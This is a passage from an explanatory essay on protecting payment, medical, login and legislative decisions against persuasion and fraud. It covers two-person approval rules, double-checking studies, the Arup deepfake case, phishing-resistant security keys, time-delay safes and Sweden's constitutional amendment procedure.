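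In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 payment requests, 100 are fraudulent. One approver pays 20 of the frauds and wrongly refuses 4,995 honest requests. Two independent approvers who must both agree pay four frauds and wrongly refuse about 9,740 honest requests. The second approver therefore stops 16 more frauds and causes about 4,745 more wrong refusals, or 297 for each extra fraud stopped. If sorting out a wrong refusal costs £20 in phone calls, the second approver is worth having once the average fraud exceeds about £5,900.

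That leaves out the checker's time. At two minutes a request, she spends about 3,300 hours, or 208 for each fraud stopped. If her mistakes correlate with the maker's at 0.5, she stops eight frauds instead of 16 and spends twice as many hours on each. Most companies therefore require a checker only for requests above a certain amount, so a persuader can avoid the check by keeping the request just below that amount, as people can with Singapore's payment hold.

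### How two people come to make one mistake

A two-person rule fails most directly when the same persuader talks to both people. A human fraudster who had to win over a clerk and her manager on the same morning had to hold two separate conversations and keep his answers consistent. An AI can hold both conversations at once, keep track of what it has told each person, and use what the clerk lets slip to persuade the manager. Even when nobody is attacking them, two employees who ask the same chatbot whether a request looks genuine tend to make the same mistakes.

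Often the persuader doesn't have to contact the checker, because the maker passes the story on. The maker says, "This is the payment the finance director rang about." The checker then hears the story from a trusted colleague who, unlike the fraudster, believes it, and the doubtful parts have already been left out or explained away.

*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) reports a small experiment on how talking affects a two-person rule, also called the "four-eyes principle". At the University of Passau, 177 people played a bribery game in groups of three. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and the bribe took effect only if both accepted. Officials who had no contact each accepted 50% of offers, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. Other pairs could first chat by text for 30 seconds. Their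 individual acceptance rate was nearly the same, at 52%, but both accepted 41% of the time. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two officials' decisions.

Half a minute of chat barely changed how often an official said yes, but it moved the pair from complete independence to more than halfway towards acting as one person. This is an unpublished student paper, the players received snacks instead of money, and the officials were choosing whether to be corrupt, not being deceived. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but the direction of the effect fits what happens when a clerk briefs her checker.

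### What nurses do when the rule says "check twice"

Many hospitals apply a two-person rule to children's medicines and require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. The observers recorded how each check went. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

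Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked 36 of these (1%) independently, meaning the checker wasn't told what her colleague had concluded. For 92.5% they did a "primed" check, in which the nurse giving the medicine shared information that could influence the checker, such as the dose she had worked out. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

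An auditor checking signatures would have concluded that the nurses followed the rule almost perfectly. But the odds of an error were only 11% lower for doses with a required double-check than for those without one, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the primed checks may still have had a modest benefit. Independent checks were too rare to evaluate. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

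Results were better where the policy let nurses decide whether to ask for a check. They asked for one on 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt and tells her colleague about it, so the colleague checks more carefully. Or, because the checks weren't assigned at random, the difference may arise because more careful nurses ask more often.

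Other studies are no more encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, ten of them observational. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 13 were of good quality, and only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. At those rates, nurses would do about 1,160 double-checks to prevent one error. If each took as long as in the Australian hospital, that would take about 124 hours.

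Researchers have also watched errors get past a double-check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors happened while staff were ordering or preparing a drug, early enough for the double-check to catch them, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong and hadn't noticed the error.

### Rank and habit

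Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, ten of which looked at why nurses skip or weaken these checks. Recurring reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. They also cite earlier findings that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and that each checker may rely on the other. A junior accountant who has to approve her director's payment is in a similar position. She will probably look for errors in the account number, but may never ask whether the director has been talking to a fraudster.

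Habit also weakens two-person checks, even when nobody pulls rank. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who spent time on children's wards concluded that the nurses' primed checks were "performative at best". The hospital required two signatures, and the nurses had found the quickest way to supply them. One, asked about a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts, reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The habit lasts because she was nearly always right. A checker who approves 999 honest payments for each fraud also learns that approving is nearly always right.

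Relying on a colleague can make each person's mistakes more frequent as well as correlated. The formula assumes that people are as careful in a pair as they are alone. Suppose that knowing someone else will look makes both a little less careful, and the persuader fools each of them 30% of the time rather than 20%. With a correlation of 0.5, the persuader fools both 19.5% of the time, so the pair protects the company barely better than one careful person working alone.

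### When both people gain from saying yes

Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle show that a pair can do worse than one person. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports a corruption game with 192 participants in Munich. A client could send an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse it, or keep it and then choose whether to do the client a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the client and cost the official 4, while the public, represented by other players or a charity, lost 24. Each group played ten rounds for real money.

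In some groups, two officials decided together. They first chose separately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the deal.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of cases. Pairs did so in 47% of cases when each official received the full bribe, and in 42% when they split it. If the two officials in each pair had decided independently, at the same rate as single officials, pairs would have completed a deal in about 6% of cases.

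No correlation can produce this result, because the formula never gives a pair a higher rate than one person. Working together must have made each official more willing to take part. Schikora's explanation is that corrupt deals need trust. An official who takes the money and does nothing gains once, but the client may then stop sending bribes. Two officials who discussed the choice were better at seeing that they would earn more by keeping the client happy, and arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

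Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the two-person rule to the bribers, so that two people had to agree before sending a bribe. The rule made no difference when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten notes that the bribers couldn't talk to each other, whereas the decision-makers in Schikora's pairs could. This is one likely reason for the different results, though the two games also differ in other ways.

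Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied lying in pairs in *The collaborative roots of corruption*. One player rolled a die in private and reported the result. The other saw that report, then did the same. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so two sixes paid €6 each. Honest pairs would match in about 17% of rounds. The pairs reported a match in 81.5%, and people who played both roles alone reported one in 55%. In five of the 20 pairs, the first player reported a six in all 20 rounds and the second player reported a match every time.

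When the player who rolled second got €1 whatever the result, matches fell to about 42%. This suggests that a sales manager whose bonus depends on a deal is a bad choice to check the payment that completes it, because she has a reason not to look closely. Someone on a fixed salary in another department is a better choice.

Later studies suggest the original estimate was too large. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that a replication of the main version found the same pattern but a smaller difference. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* tested players face to face and found that those whose report decided the payoff lied more in pairs than alone, and that lying spread as partners kept working together. By contrast, the seven preregistered studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found no credible evidence that feeling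 committed to another person makes people more dishonest. Those studies were about loyalty, though, and a shared payoff may matter more.

Most victims of persuasion aren't taking bribes, so these experiments apply to them only partly. The experiments are most relevant when a persuader offers both employees something they want, such as closing the quarter on target or getting praise from the chief executive. The persuader can then succeed without completely deceiving the checker, as long as she prefers not to ask questions.

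### The meeting where everyone else was fake

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong at the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They asked for confidential transfers, and the employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The fraudsters had faked the meeting using pre-recorded deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos of real people.

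Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, breaks the case into three steps: an email, a conference call, and instructions by messaging app. Interrupting the call to check who was on it would have seemed unprofessional, and the request for secrecy discouraged asking anyone else. Ashraf records no attempt to verify the request through a channel the fraudsters didn't control.

That check was missing. To the employee, several people seemed to have agreed to the payment, which looks much safer than one person's word. But one group of fraudsters controlled every face on the screen, so their agreement was no better evidence than a single email. Ashraf doesn't mention a second approver inside the company. If there was one, that person either believed the same story or trusted the employee who did.

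Calling the real chief financial officer on the number in the company's directory would probably have ended the fraud, because the fraudsters, who were using a recording, couldn't have answered that phone. A payment system that accepted approval only through a colleague's own login would also have helped, because the impostors on the screen didn't have one.

Ashraf proposes a routine called "Calm, Check, Confirm" for requests like this. Anyone who gets a high-value request waits at least five minutes before starting to authorise it, however urgent it seems. They then verify it using contact details the company already had on file. Above a set amount, two people must approve the request, and each must verify it separately.

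Ashraf says that no controlled experiment has yet tested his model, and he has applied his method for classifying cases only to the Hong Kong fraud. Researchers could test his prediction that companies with a compulsory pause will fall victim to such attacks less often than similar companies without one.

The five-minute pause is probably the weakest part. Five minutes is too short for the persuader's effect to fade much, and the ten-minute wait in Grimm and Mengel's bargaining experiment seems to have worked by letting anger cool. An employee who calmly believes a well-argued lie will still believe it five minutes later. The pause is useful mainly because it gives her time to make the phone call, so a rule that requires the call would provide most of the benefit without a mandatory wait.

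Ashraf also argues that two independent approvers help because deceiving both at once takes an attacker much more effort than deceiving one. That was true of human fraudsters, but a chatbot can hold a second conversation with almost no extra effort. The attacker still has to find out who the checker is and get her to answer, and a company can make both difficult.

### Keeping the checker independent

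The best way to lower the correlation is to give the checker her own information. She should see the original contract and the supplier's record, and form her own view before she reads the clerk's. In a hospital, the checker works out the dose herself and then compares the two answers. This is slow, which is a reason to require it for only a few decisions. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend limiting required checks to higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and time to do them.

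The second person also needs her own channel for checking the request, and she should start the contact herself. If she replies to the fraudster's email or calls the number in it, she will reach the fraudster. If she instead uses a supplier's number from a record that existed before the request, he can answer only if he has altered the record or taken over the phone line. As more companies call back to verify requests, Ashraf expects attackers to intercept those calls and answer with a cloned voice. The number therefore needs protection too, for instance a rule against changing a supplier's contact details and bank details in the same week.

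Companies can make it harder for a persuader to find the person who will approve a payment by choosing the approver at random after the clerk has submitted it. Clark and Wilson suggested random selection to make it harder for colleagues to conspire. It works badly in a firm with two people in accounts, where everybody knows who will approve. The owner of such a firm can at least check the bank statement herself each week, which finds fraud after the fact and limits how long it runs.

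Many systems need approval from any two members of a team so that work can continue when someone is away, but this can undo the rule's protection. Suppose a persuader can fool each of a team's five members 20% of the time, and their judgements are independent. If he can approach all five, the chance that at least two say yes is about 26%, compared with 4% against two fixed approvers and 20% against one employee deciding alone. Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy has the same weakness, since a caller whom one approver refuses can try another.

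The remedy is to let one refusal end the request. The system then sends the rest of the team the reason, and only someone senior can reopen requests for the same payee. The persuader gets one chance with two people he didn't choose, and each failed attempt warns the others. Honest suppliers will sometimes have to wait while the senior person sorts out a mistaken refusal.

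## Locks that a persuaded person cannot open

A persuader can still convince a second approver to say yes. With a time lock on a bank vault, nobody can open the door before the set hour. If that hour is 9:00, even a manager who knows the combination can't open the vault at midnight, whether a robber threatens him or a con artist persuades him.

### Giving up the power to comply

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that having fewer options can make a person safer. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss any worker who votes for a party he opposes. If a worker can prove how she voted, the threat may succeed. A secret ballot leaves her no way to prove it, so the employer can't tell whom to punish and has little reason to threaten anyone. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if she were free to show her ballot paper, he would order her to.

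*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives smaller examples. Some trucks carried a sign that read "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". A rule at Yale stopped instructors from changing recorded grades, so students had nothing to gain by pleading or complaining.

Most of Schelling's examples are about threats. A manager with a gun to his head doesn't want to open the vault and is glad that he can't. A persuaded person does want to open it and will help the persuader look for a way, so a lock against persuasion has to hold against its own owner. A promise is too weak for this because, unlike a time lock, it can fail when someone argues that it doesn't apply. Schelling describes how a negotiator can free an opponent from a commitment by showing him that it doesn't really bind him. In the same way, if a woman has promised her daughter not to send money to strangers,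 a fraudster can give her a very good argument that the bank's fraud team aren't strangers.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't act on the song, and tells them not to untie him, however much he begs. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The wax kept the men who could untie him from hearing the song.

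Locks of this kind come closer to memory safety than holds or second approvals do. On the five tests for a procedure, the vault's guarantee is exact, a machine enforces it, and the attacker's skill makes no difference. Real locks mostly fail the tests about other paths and exceptions, because there may also be money in an unlocked drawer or somebody can switch the lock off.

### Login keys that check the address

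A password works for anyone who types it, and the six-digit code that many companies use as a second check works the same way until it expires. A fraudster can copy a company's login page, collect both from an employee, and enter them on the real page a few seconds later.

A security key is a small device that an employee plugs into her computer, though a phone or laptop can do the same job. It follows standards from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. As CADE's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* explains, the device creates two linked cryptographic keys for each website. The private key stays on the device, and the website stores the public key, with which it can check the private key's signatures. A login then goes like this:

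1. The employee opens the login page and types her name and password.
2. The website sends a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The device looks for a private key registered for that address. If it finds one, she touches the device, and it signs data that includes the challenge and the address.
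5. The website checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the address is its own.

A fraudster running a fake page can fetch a real challenge from the real site and pass it on. But the browser gives the device the fake page's address, and the device has no key for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if the device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it. W3C's *Web Authentication* describes this check as an integral part of the system's security.

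Even if the employee is certain that the page is genuine, she can't override the browser's check of its address. She never sees the private key, so she has nothing useful to type in or read out over the phone. Using a fingerprint doesn't change this, because it only unlocks the private key on the device, as *WebAuthn Level 3* explains. She can't give the fraudster her login without sending him the device.

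The standard has an exception for companies that use several addresses, such as one for each country. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes how such a company publishes a list of its addresses at a fixed place on its website, so that one key works for all of them. The exception is well designed because the company writes the list, so a persuader can't add an address to it by convincing a user.

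### Three people fooled, no way in

On 20 July 2022, an attacker tried to get past these keys at Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure and security company. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that within a minute, at least 76 employees received a text message with a link to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. Three employees entered their names and passwords, which the page immediately forwarded to the attacker. The attacker tried to log in with them but failed because he or she didn't have the employees' keys. At about the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, another technology company.

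Three people out of 76 is about 4%, at a company that trains its staff to report anything suspicious. At that rate, an attacker who texts 76 people has about a 95% chance of fooling at least one. Cloudflare's security team confirmed within three minutes that company devices were blocking the page, and reset the stolen passwords within 48 minutes. But an attacker needs only seconds to use a stolen password and code, so without the keys this response would probably have been too slow.

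Google began requiring keys for its staff in early 2017 and said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account phished since. Cloudflare (2022) reported no successful phishing since February 2021, when it began accepting only phishing-resistant second checks. Both companies were judging their own security, and both sell security products. The failed attack is better evidence than either record, because the attacker had working passwords and only the keys were left to stop him.

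Attackers can still get around the keys. If a company accepts codes from staff who have forgotten their key, attackers can use a fake page to tell them the key isn't working and ask for a code. The page that targeted Cloudflare's staff also tried to download remote-control software, which would have let the attacker use an employee's computer after she had logged in, but nobody got that far. In February 2024, Cloudflare disclosed that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems the previous November. The intruder used credentials that had been exposed in a breach at Okta, Cloudflare's login supplier, and that Cloudflare had failed to replace. Those credentials were used by software, so nobody had to touch a key.

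A login key, like a password or code, protects its owner from a persuader who needs to get into the account himself, but not from one who talks her into making the payment.

### Safes that open five minutes late

Pharmacies keep opioids such as oxycodone, which robbers can sell by the pill. With a time-delay safe, a pharmacist who enters the right combination still has to wait, usually five minutes, before the door opens. Patients hardly notice the delay, but a robber has to stand in front of the cameras while somebody may be calling the police.

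The most careful study comes from British Columbia, where the pharmacists' regulator made these safes compulsory in September 2015. Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, compared monthly police counts before and after the change, adjusting for season and existing trends. In Vancouver, robberies fell by 83% in their full model and 94% in a simpler one. The full model's margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 30% to about 96%. Two other regions showed gradual declines of about 20% a month, but one decline appeared only in the simpler model and the other met only a lenient statistical standard. Vancouver Island showed no effect, perhaps because it had so few robberies to begin with.

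The study can't separate the effect of the safes from that of the cameras, alarms and warning signs that the regulator required at the same time. The regulator also paid for the study, and one of its staff and a Vancouver police officer were among the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the design can't prove cause and effect. Still, pharmacy robberies in Vancouver had been rising for years while robberies in general were falling, and then pharmacy robberies nearly stopped.

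Other Canadian provinces later copied the rule. Toronto police counted 10 pharmacy robberies in the first months of 2024, down from 60 in the same period a year earlier, according to Global News (2024). In the US, CVS Health reports from its own figures that robberies fell by 70% at its Indianapolis stores and by 50% across the places where it had installed these safes.

Some of these falls would probably have happened anyway, because regulators tend to act when robberies are unusually high. Peel Regional Police's *Peel Police Crime Prevention Efforts Lead to Drop in Pharmacy Robberies* (2025) reports that robberies in Peel, next to Toronto, rose by 234% in 2021 and another 400% in 2022, then fell by 59% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. For every 10 robberies in 2020, there were about 33 in 2021, 167 in 2022, 68 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. Robberies in 2024 were therefore about 90% below their peak but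 still about 70% above their 2020 level.

A safe also protects only what the staff put in it. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy* reports that some pharmacies that broke the rule had narcotics on counters or in drawers, safes with the door left open, or override codes that skipped the delay. Some managers had signed declarations that they had a safe when they didn't. No robber had persuaded them to do this. They presumably found the delay annoying, but these lapses would still have helped an attacker.

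A five-minute delay deters a robber because his risk of arrest rises while he waits. A fraudster on the phone can wait five minutes without any risk, and a chatbot can wait five days. A lock against persuasion therefore needs a much longer delay than one against robbery, or a mechanism that doesn't depend on time.

### Limits people set on themselves

Several Singaporean banks offer a "money lock", which CNA describes as a way for customers to set aside money that nobody can transfer out digitally. Suppose the retired woman has S$80,000 and locks S$70,000 of it. A persuader can then get her to send at most S$10,000 from her phone, however convincing he is. She can choose this limit in advance based on her normal monthly spending.

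If she could remove the lock in the app, it would give her little protection, because the fraudster would just add that step to his instructions. A better design lets her tighten the limit immediately but makes her wait, or visit a branch, to loosen it. If she tightens it too much, she suffers some inconvenience, while a persuader who wants it loosened has to keep her convinced for longer or get her to talk to a member of staff.

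GAMSTOP, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, lets a person bar herself from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and she can't cancel early. When the period ends, the bar stays in place until she asks for its removal. This protects her from casino marketing as well as her own impulses, because she can't get into a licensed site even if an advertisement makes her want to play. But unlicensed operators don't have to take part, and they are probably the least scrupulous about whom they persuade.

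An owner can also share control of an account. Some cryptocurrency accounts send money only when the payment is signed with a set number of separate keys, for example two out of three. This is a two-person rule that software enforces. Unlike with most bank accounts, if too many keys are lost, nobody can restore the owner's access. Assume that each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, that a persuader who has convinced the owner has a 20% chance of convincing each of the other key holders, and that all these chances are independent.

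| Keys needed | Persuader gets enough keys | Owner loses access within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 36% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 0.1% |

Requiring two out of two keys protects the owner well against persuasion but nearly doubles her risk of losing everything. Requiring three out of five is safer on both counts, but she needs four people she trusts and has to ask two of them to approve each payment. The figures assume that a different person holds each key. If two of three keys are required and she keeps two in her own desk, a persuader has to convince only her.

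### The people who can reset the lock

Schelling illustrated the main weakness of such commitments with a house sale. A buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Now he can't sensibly pay $17,000, so the seller seems to have to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet has mostly moved the bargaining to the third party, and it helps the buyer only if the third party is harder to reach or has less reason to give in.

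A company's help desk is easy to reach, and its staff have good reason to grant a caller's request, because their job is to get locked-out colleagues working again. In April 2025, attackers broke into the systems of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, which then stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used sophisticated impersonation to get in, and that an outside company had been involved. In attacks of this type, the caller typically poses as an employee who can't log in and asks for a reset. The help desk then issues a new password and second login check, so the caller doesn't need the employee's existing ones.

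An attacker can also get past a security key if the help desk can register a new one for anyone who sounds convincing. His chance of getting in is then at least as high as his chance of fooling the help desk. An AI that can imitate an employee's voice and answer questions about her job raises that chance, and it can try again the next day with a different member of staff.

Companies can start by making resets rare. If a firm has 10,000 employees and 5% lose their key each year, the help desk gets about 500 reset requests, or ten a week, and a false one doesn't stand out. If every employee registers a spare key and the losses are independent, only about 25 a year will lose both. The firm can then treat each of those requests as a serious event and ask the employee to come in with identification.

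For employees who can't come in, the firm can build the same kind of lock into the reset. The help desk's software could prevent workers from registering a new key until the employee's manager confirms the request with his own key, so a worker who believes the caller's story still can't complete the reset. The manager might believe the story too, but he should phone the employee on the number in the company's records before he confirms, and he probably knows her well enough to notice something odd.

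A delay also works better on resets than on payments that the customer wants to make. According to CNA, Singapore requires banks to block certain activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, the feature that approves her transactions. If a thief has set up the token, the real customer wants to stop him, so an alert to her old phone may be enough. The wait protects her less if the thief has persuaded her to expect the alert and ignore it.

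The people who can perform resets also need protection from persuasion. A help desk that accepts requests only through a form with fixed questions gives a caller little room to describe his dying mother or the meeting that starts in four minutes. This will sometimes be unkind to an honest employee with a real emergency, but it's probably worth it for accounts that can change other people's access, since one wrong reset there can give an attacker access to the whole company.

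### When the lock is wrong

Locks can endanger the people who can't open them. A robber who doesn't know about the time delay, or doesn't believe in it, may hurt a pharmacist who truthfully says she can't open the safe any faster. Schelling stresses that a commitment works against a threat only if the other side learns of it in time, which is why the safes come with signs on the door. The signs don't deter everyone. Peel police said in 2025 that 75% of attempted pharmacy robberies that year had failed, but staff still had to go through those attempts.

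Lockouts can hurt people even when there is no attacker. An employee who loses both her keys while travelling may be unable to work for days, and a woman whose savings are locked may need them on a Sunday for an operation abroad. Keeping some money unlocked covers small emergencies. For large ones, somebody has to be able to open the lock and should first check the reason independently, for example by phoning the hospital on its published number.

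In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him tied up or the one begging them to let him go. The crew have good reason to trust the earlier one, because he gave his order before he heard the Sirens and knew what they would do to him. Few people who lock their savings know the future so well. A woman who locked hers three years ago couldn't have known that her daughter would now need the money, and it would be a mistake to treat her earlier decision as wiser just because it came first. An expiry date reduces this problem because she has to decide every year or two whether she still wants the lock.

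Many locks also bind people who never asked for them. Elster quotes his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster calls this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. A regulator required the pharmacists in British Columbia to use safes, and employers require their employees to use login keys. Imposing a lock is easier to justify when it protects something that belongs to others, such as a company's customer records, than when it keeps a competent adult from her own money.

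A persuader can use commitments too. A salesman who gets a customer to sign a five-year contract, or to put her savings into a fund that allows no early withdrawals, keeps her from acting on any later doubts. So a bank can let a customer lock money in her own account immediately, but it should make her wait before she locks it into somebody else's.

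## Required delays in legislatures, votes and company decisions

A lock suits an act that is nearly always wrong, such as a stranger logging in as an employee. Parliaments, shareholders and voters need to be able to approve changes, because laws and companies have to change. So the rules for group decisions mostly slow the group down but let it decide. Legislators vote on a bill several times on different days, and a bidder for a company has to give that company's shareholders a few weeks to answer.

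When a group decision is delayed, someone usually has a reason to use the time. A retired woman who orders a transfer may hear only from the fraudster during a 24-hour hold, but when a government publishes a bill, the opposition, the newspapers and the people it would hurt can start arguing against it the same day. How well the delay works depends mostly on whether those people are allowed to speak and whether anyone has to listen.

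### Readings, second chambers and notice

A British bill goes through several readings. At the first, a clerk only announces the title. At the second, members of the House of Commons debate whether the country needs the law. A committee then works through the text line by line, and the whole House considers changes before it votes on the finished bill at third reading. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, then repeats the process. The Commons can overrule the Lords on most bills, but only by passing them again in a later session, which takes about a year.

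Notice rules are a simpler kind of delay. A British public company, for example, has to tell its shareholders about its annual meeting at least 21 days ahead. Without such a rule, whoever has a majority in the room can call a vote while opponents are absent. Notice also gives opponents time to respond. If a persuader wins over seven members of a 13-member committee, they can't use that majority the same day, and the other six have time to win one member back.

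| Delay | Hurried decision it blocks | Who can speak in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Several readings of a bill | A law that members pass on the day they first see it | Opposition members, expert witnesses, the press |
| Second chamber | A law that only a brief majority in one house wants | Members of the other house |
| Notice before a vote | A vote that opponents don't know about | Members or shareholders who would otherwise hear afterwards |
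| Two votes with an election between them | A constitutional change by a single parliament | Every voter |
| Minimum period for a takeover offer | A sale before shareholders can judge the price | The company's board and rival bidders |

### Sweden votes twice

*The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of Sweden's constitution, requires the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, to pass any constitutional change twice in identical wording, with a general election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026), a notice about pending amendments, the rule is meant to protect democracy by leaving time for reflection.

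At least nine months must also pass between the day the proposal reaches the chamber and the election. A Swedish government can call an early election, which has to take place within three months. Without the nine-month rule, a government could take advantage of public panic to submit an amendment, win the first vote, call an election while people were still frightened and win the second vote within half a year.

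Opponents can also get a referendum on the amendment, held on election day, if 35 of the 349 members request it within 15 days of the first vote and at least a third of the members support the request. The proposal fails if most referendum voters reject it and the votes against exceed half the number of valid votes in the election. With six million valid election votes, defeating it would take more than three million votes against.

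In 2026 the Riksdag used the procedure for a package that made abortion a constitutional right. The package also allowed future laws to take citizenship from some people with dual nationality and to restrict associations that engage in serious crime for profit. According to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026), members first approved the package on 20 May and Swedes elected a new parliament on 13 September. The new members approved the same text on 11 November, 25 weeks after the first vote, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Unless a committee had made an exception, the nine-month rule required the proposal to reach the chamber by about mid-December 2025, which gave opponents about 11 months before the final vote.

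Even if an AI had persuaded every member to support the citizenship clause in May, the clause would still have needed the support of the parliament elected in September, because no single parliament can change the constitution.

The final vote was 292 to 51. Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution* reports that the Left Party and the Greens voted against the package, even though they support the right to abortion, because members couldn't vote on each part separately. This is a drawback of requiring both parliaments to approve identical wording. If the second parliament finds a flaw during the wait, it can still only accept or reject the text. Without the requirement, though, somebody could slip in a last-minute clause that the earlier debate hadn't covered.

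Until now, a constitutional amendment in Sweden has needed only a simple majority of those voting in each of the Riksdag's two votes. The Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026) records a change that members first passed in October 2025 and confirmed in November 2026. From 1 April 2027, an amendment must have the support of at least half of all members (175) in the first vote and at least two-thirds (233) in the second. A delay stops a majority that exists for only a few months, but it takes the higher threshold to stop a party that keeps a majority of one or two seats through an election.

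### Do strict rules reduce the number of changes?

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), the constitutional scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested the expectation that countries with slow and difficult amendment rules change their constitutions less often. They compared how often countries amended their constitutions with features of the amendment rule, such as the size of the majority, the number of bodies that have to agree and whether members have to vote again in a later session. They also included a measure of each country's habits, or "amendment culture", based on the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution.

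The habits predicted the number of amendments better than the rules did. Countries that required votes in more than one session amended somewhat more often than others, though the requirement was presumably meant to make amendments less frequent.

The result is a reason to be less confident that a delay prevents much change overall, but the measure of culture has a weakness. Countries that replace their constitutions often keep the old amendment rule. If France or Peru rarely amended either of its last two constitutions, the comparison can't easily separate the effect of habit from the effect of a strict rule that both constitutions shared.

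A strict rule can stop an amendment that people want, but a country with a loose rule may still leave its constitution alone for 30 years because nobody wants to change it. That makes the average difference between countries with strict rules and countries with loose ones hard to detect, especially in small samples.

Other researchers disagree about whether strict rules go with fewer constitutional amendments. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six studies that found they do and four that found no effect. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) examined national attitudes instead, using up to 128 periods under a constitution in 54 countries. Countries with more individualistic cultures amended more often, and countries where people dislike uncertainty amended less.

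None of this research measures whether delays prevent bad decisions, which is their main purpose. A parliament that has to wait a year might pass as many amendments as before but avoid the two or three it would have regretted. To test this, researchers would have to compare the quality of hurried and unhurried amendments, for example by counting how many of each a later parliament reversed or a court struck down.

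### The urgent route

Most slow procedures have a faster alternative, which a persuader in a hurry will look for. Sweden's nine-month rule has a well-designed exception. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution can waive the rule only if five-sixths of its members agree, so the shortcut needs far wider support than the amendment itself. The waiver shortens the wait before the election, but the election must still take place.

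The requirement for legal review is easier to avoid. Before the Riksdag passes certain kinds of law, such as those that limit access to official documents, a council of senior judges must examine the draft. The government can skip this step if the delay would cause serious harm. It must then tell the Riksdag why, but the law is valid even if the reason was poor.

Sweden has now added a larger exception. On 11 November 2026, the Riksdag voted 322 to 21 for crisis rules that let it give the government special powers in a severe peacetime crisis if a qualified majority agrees. Teige (2026), in *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?*, reports that the government can also activate emergency powers itself when it clearly can't wait for parliament, and must then submit its decision for review as soon as possible. A persuader who wants those powers used now only has to convince a few ministers that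 there is no time to ask parliament.

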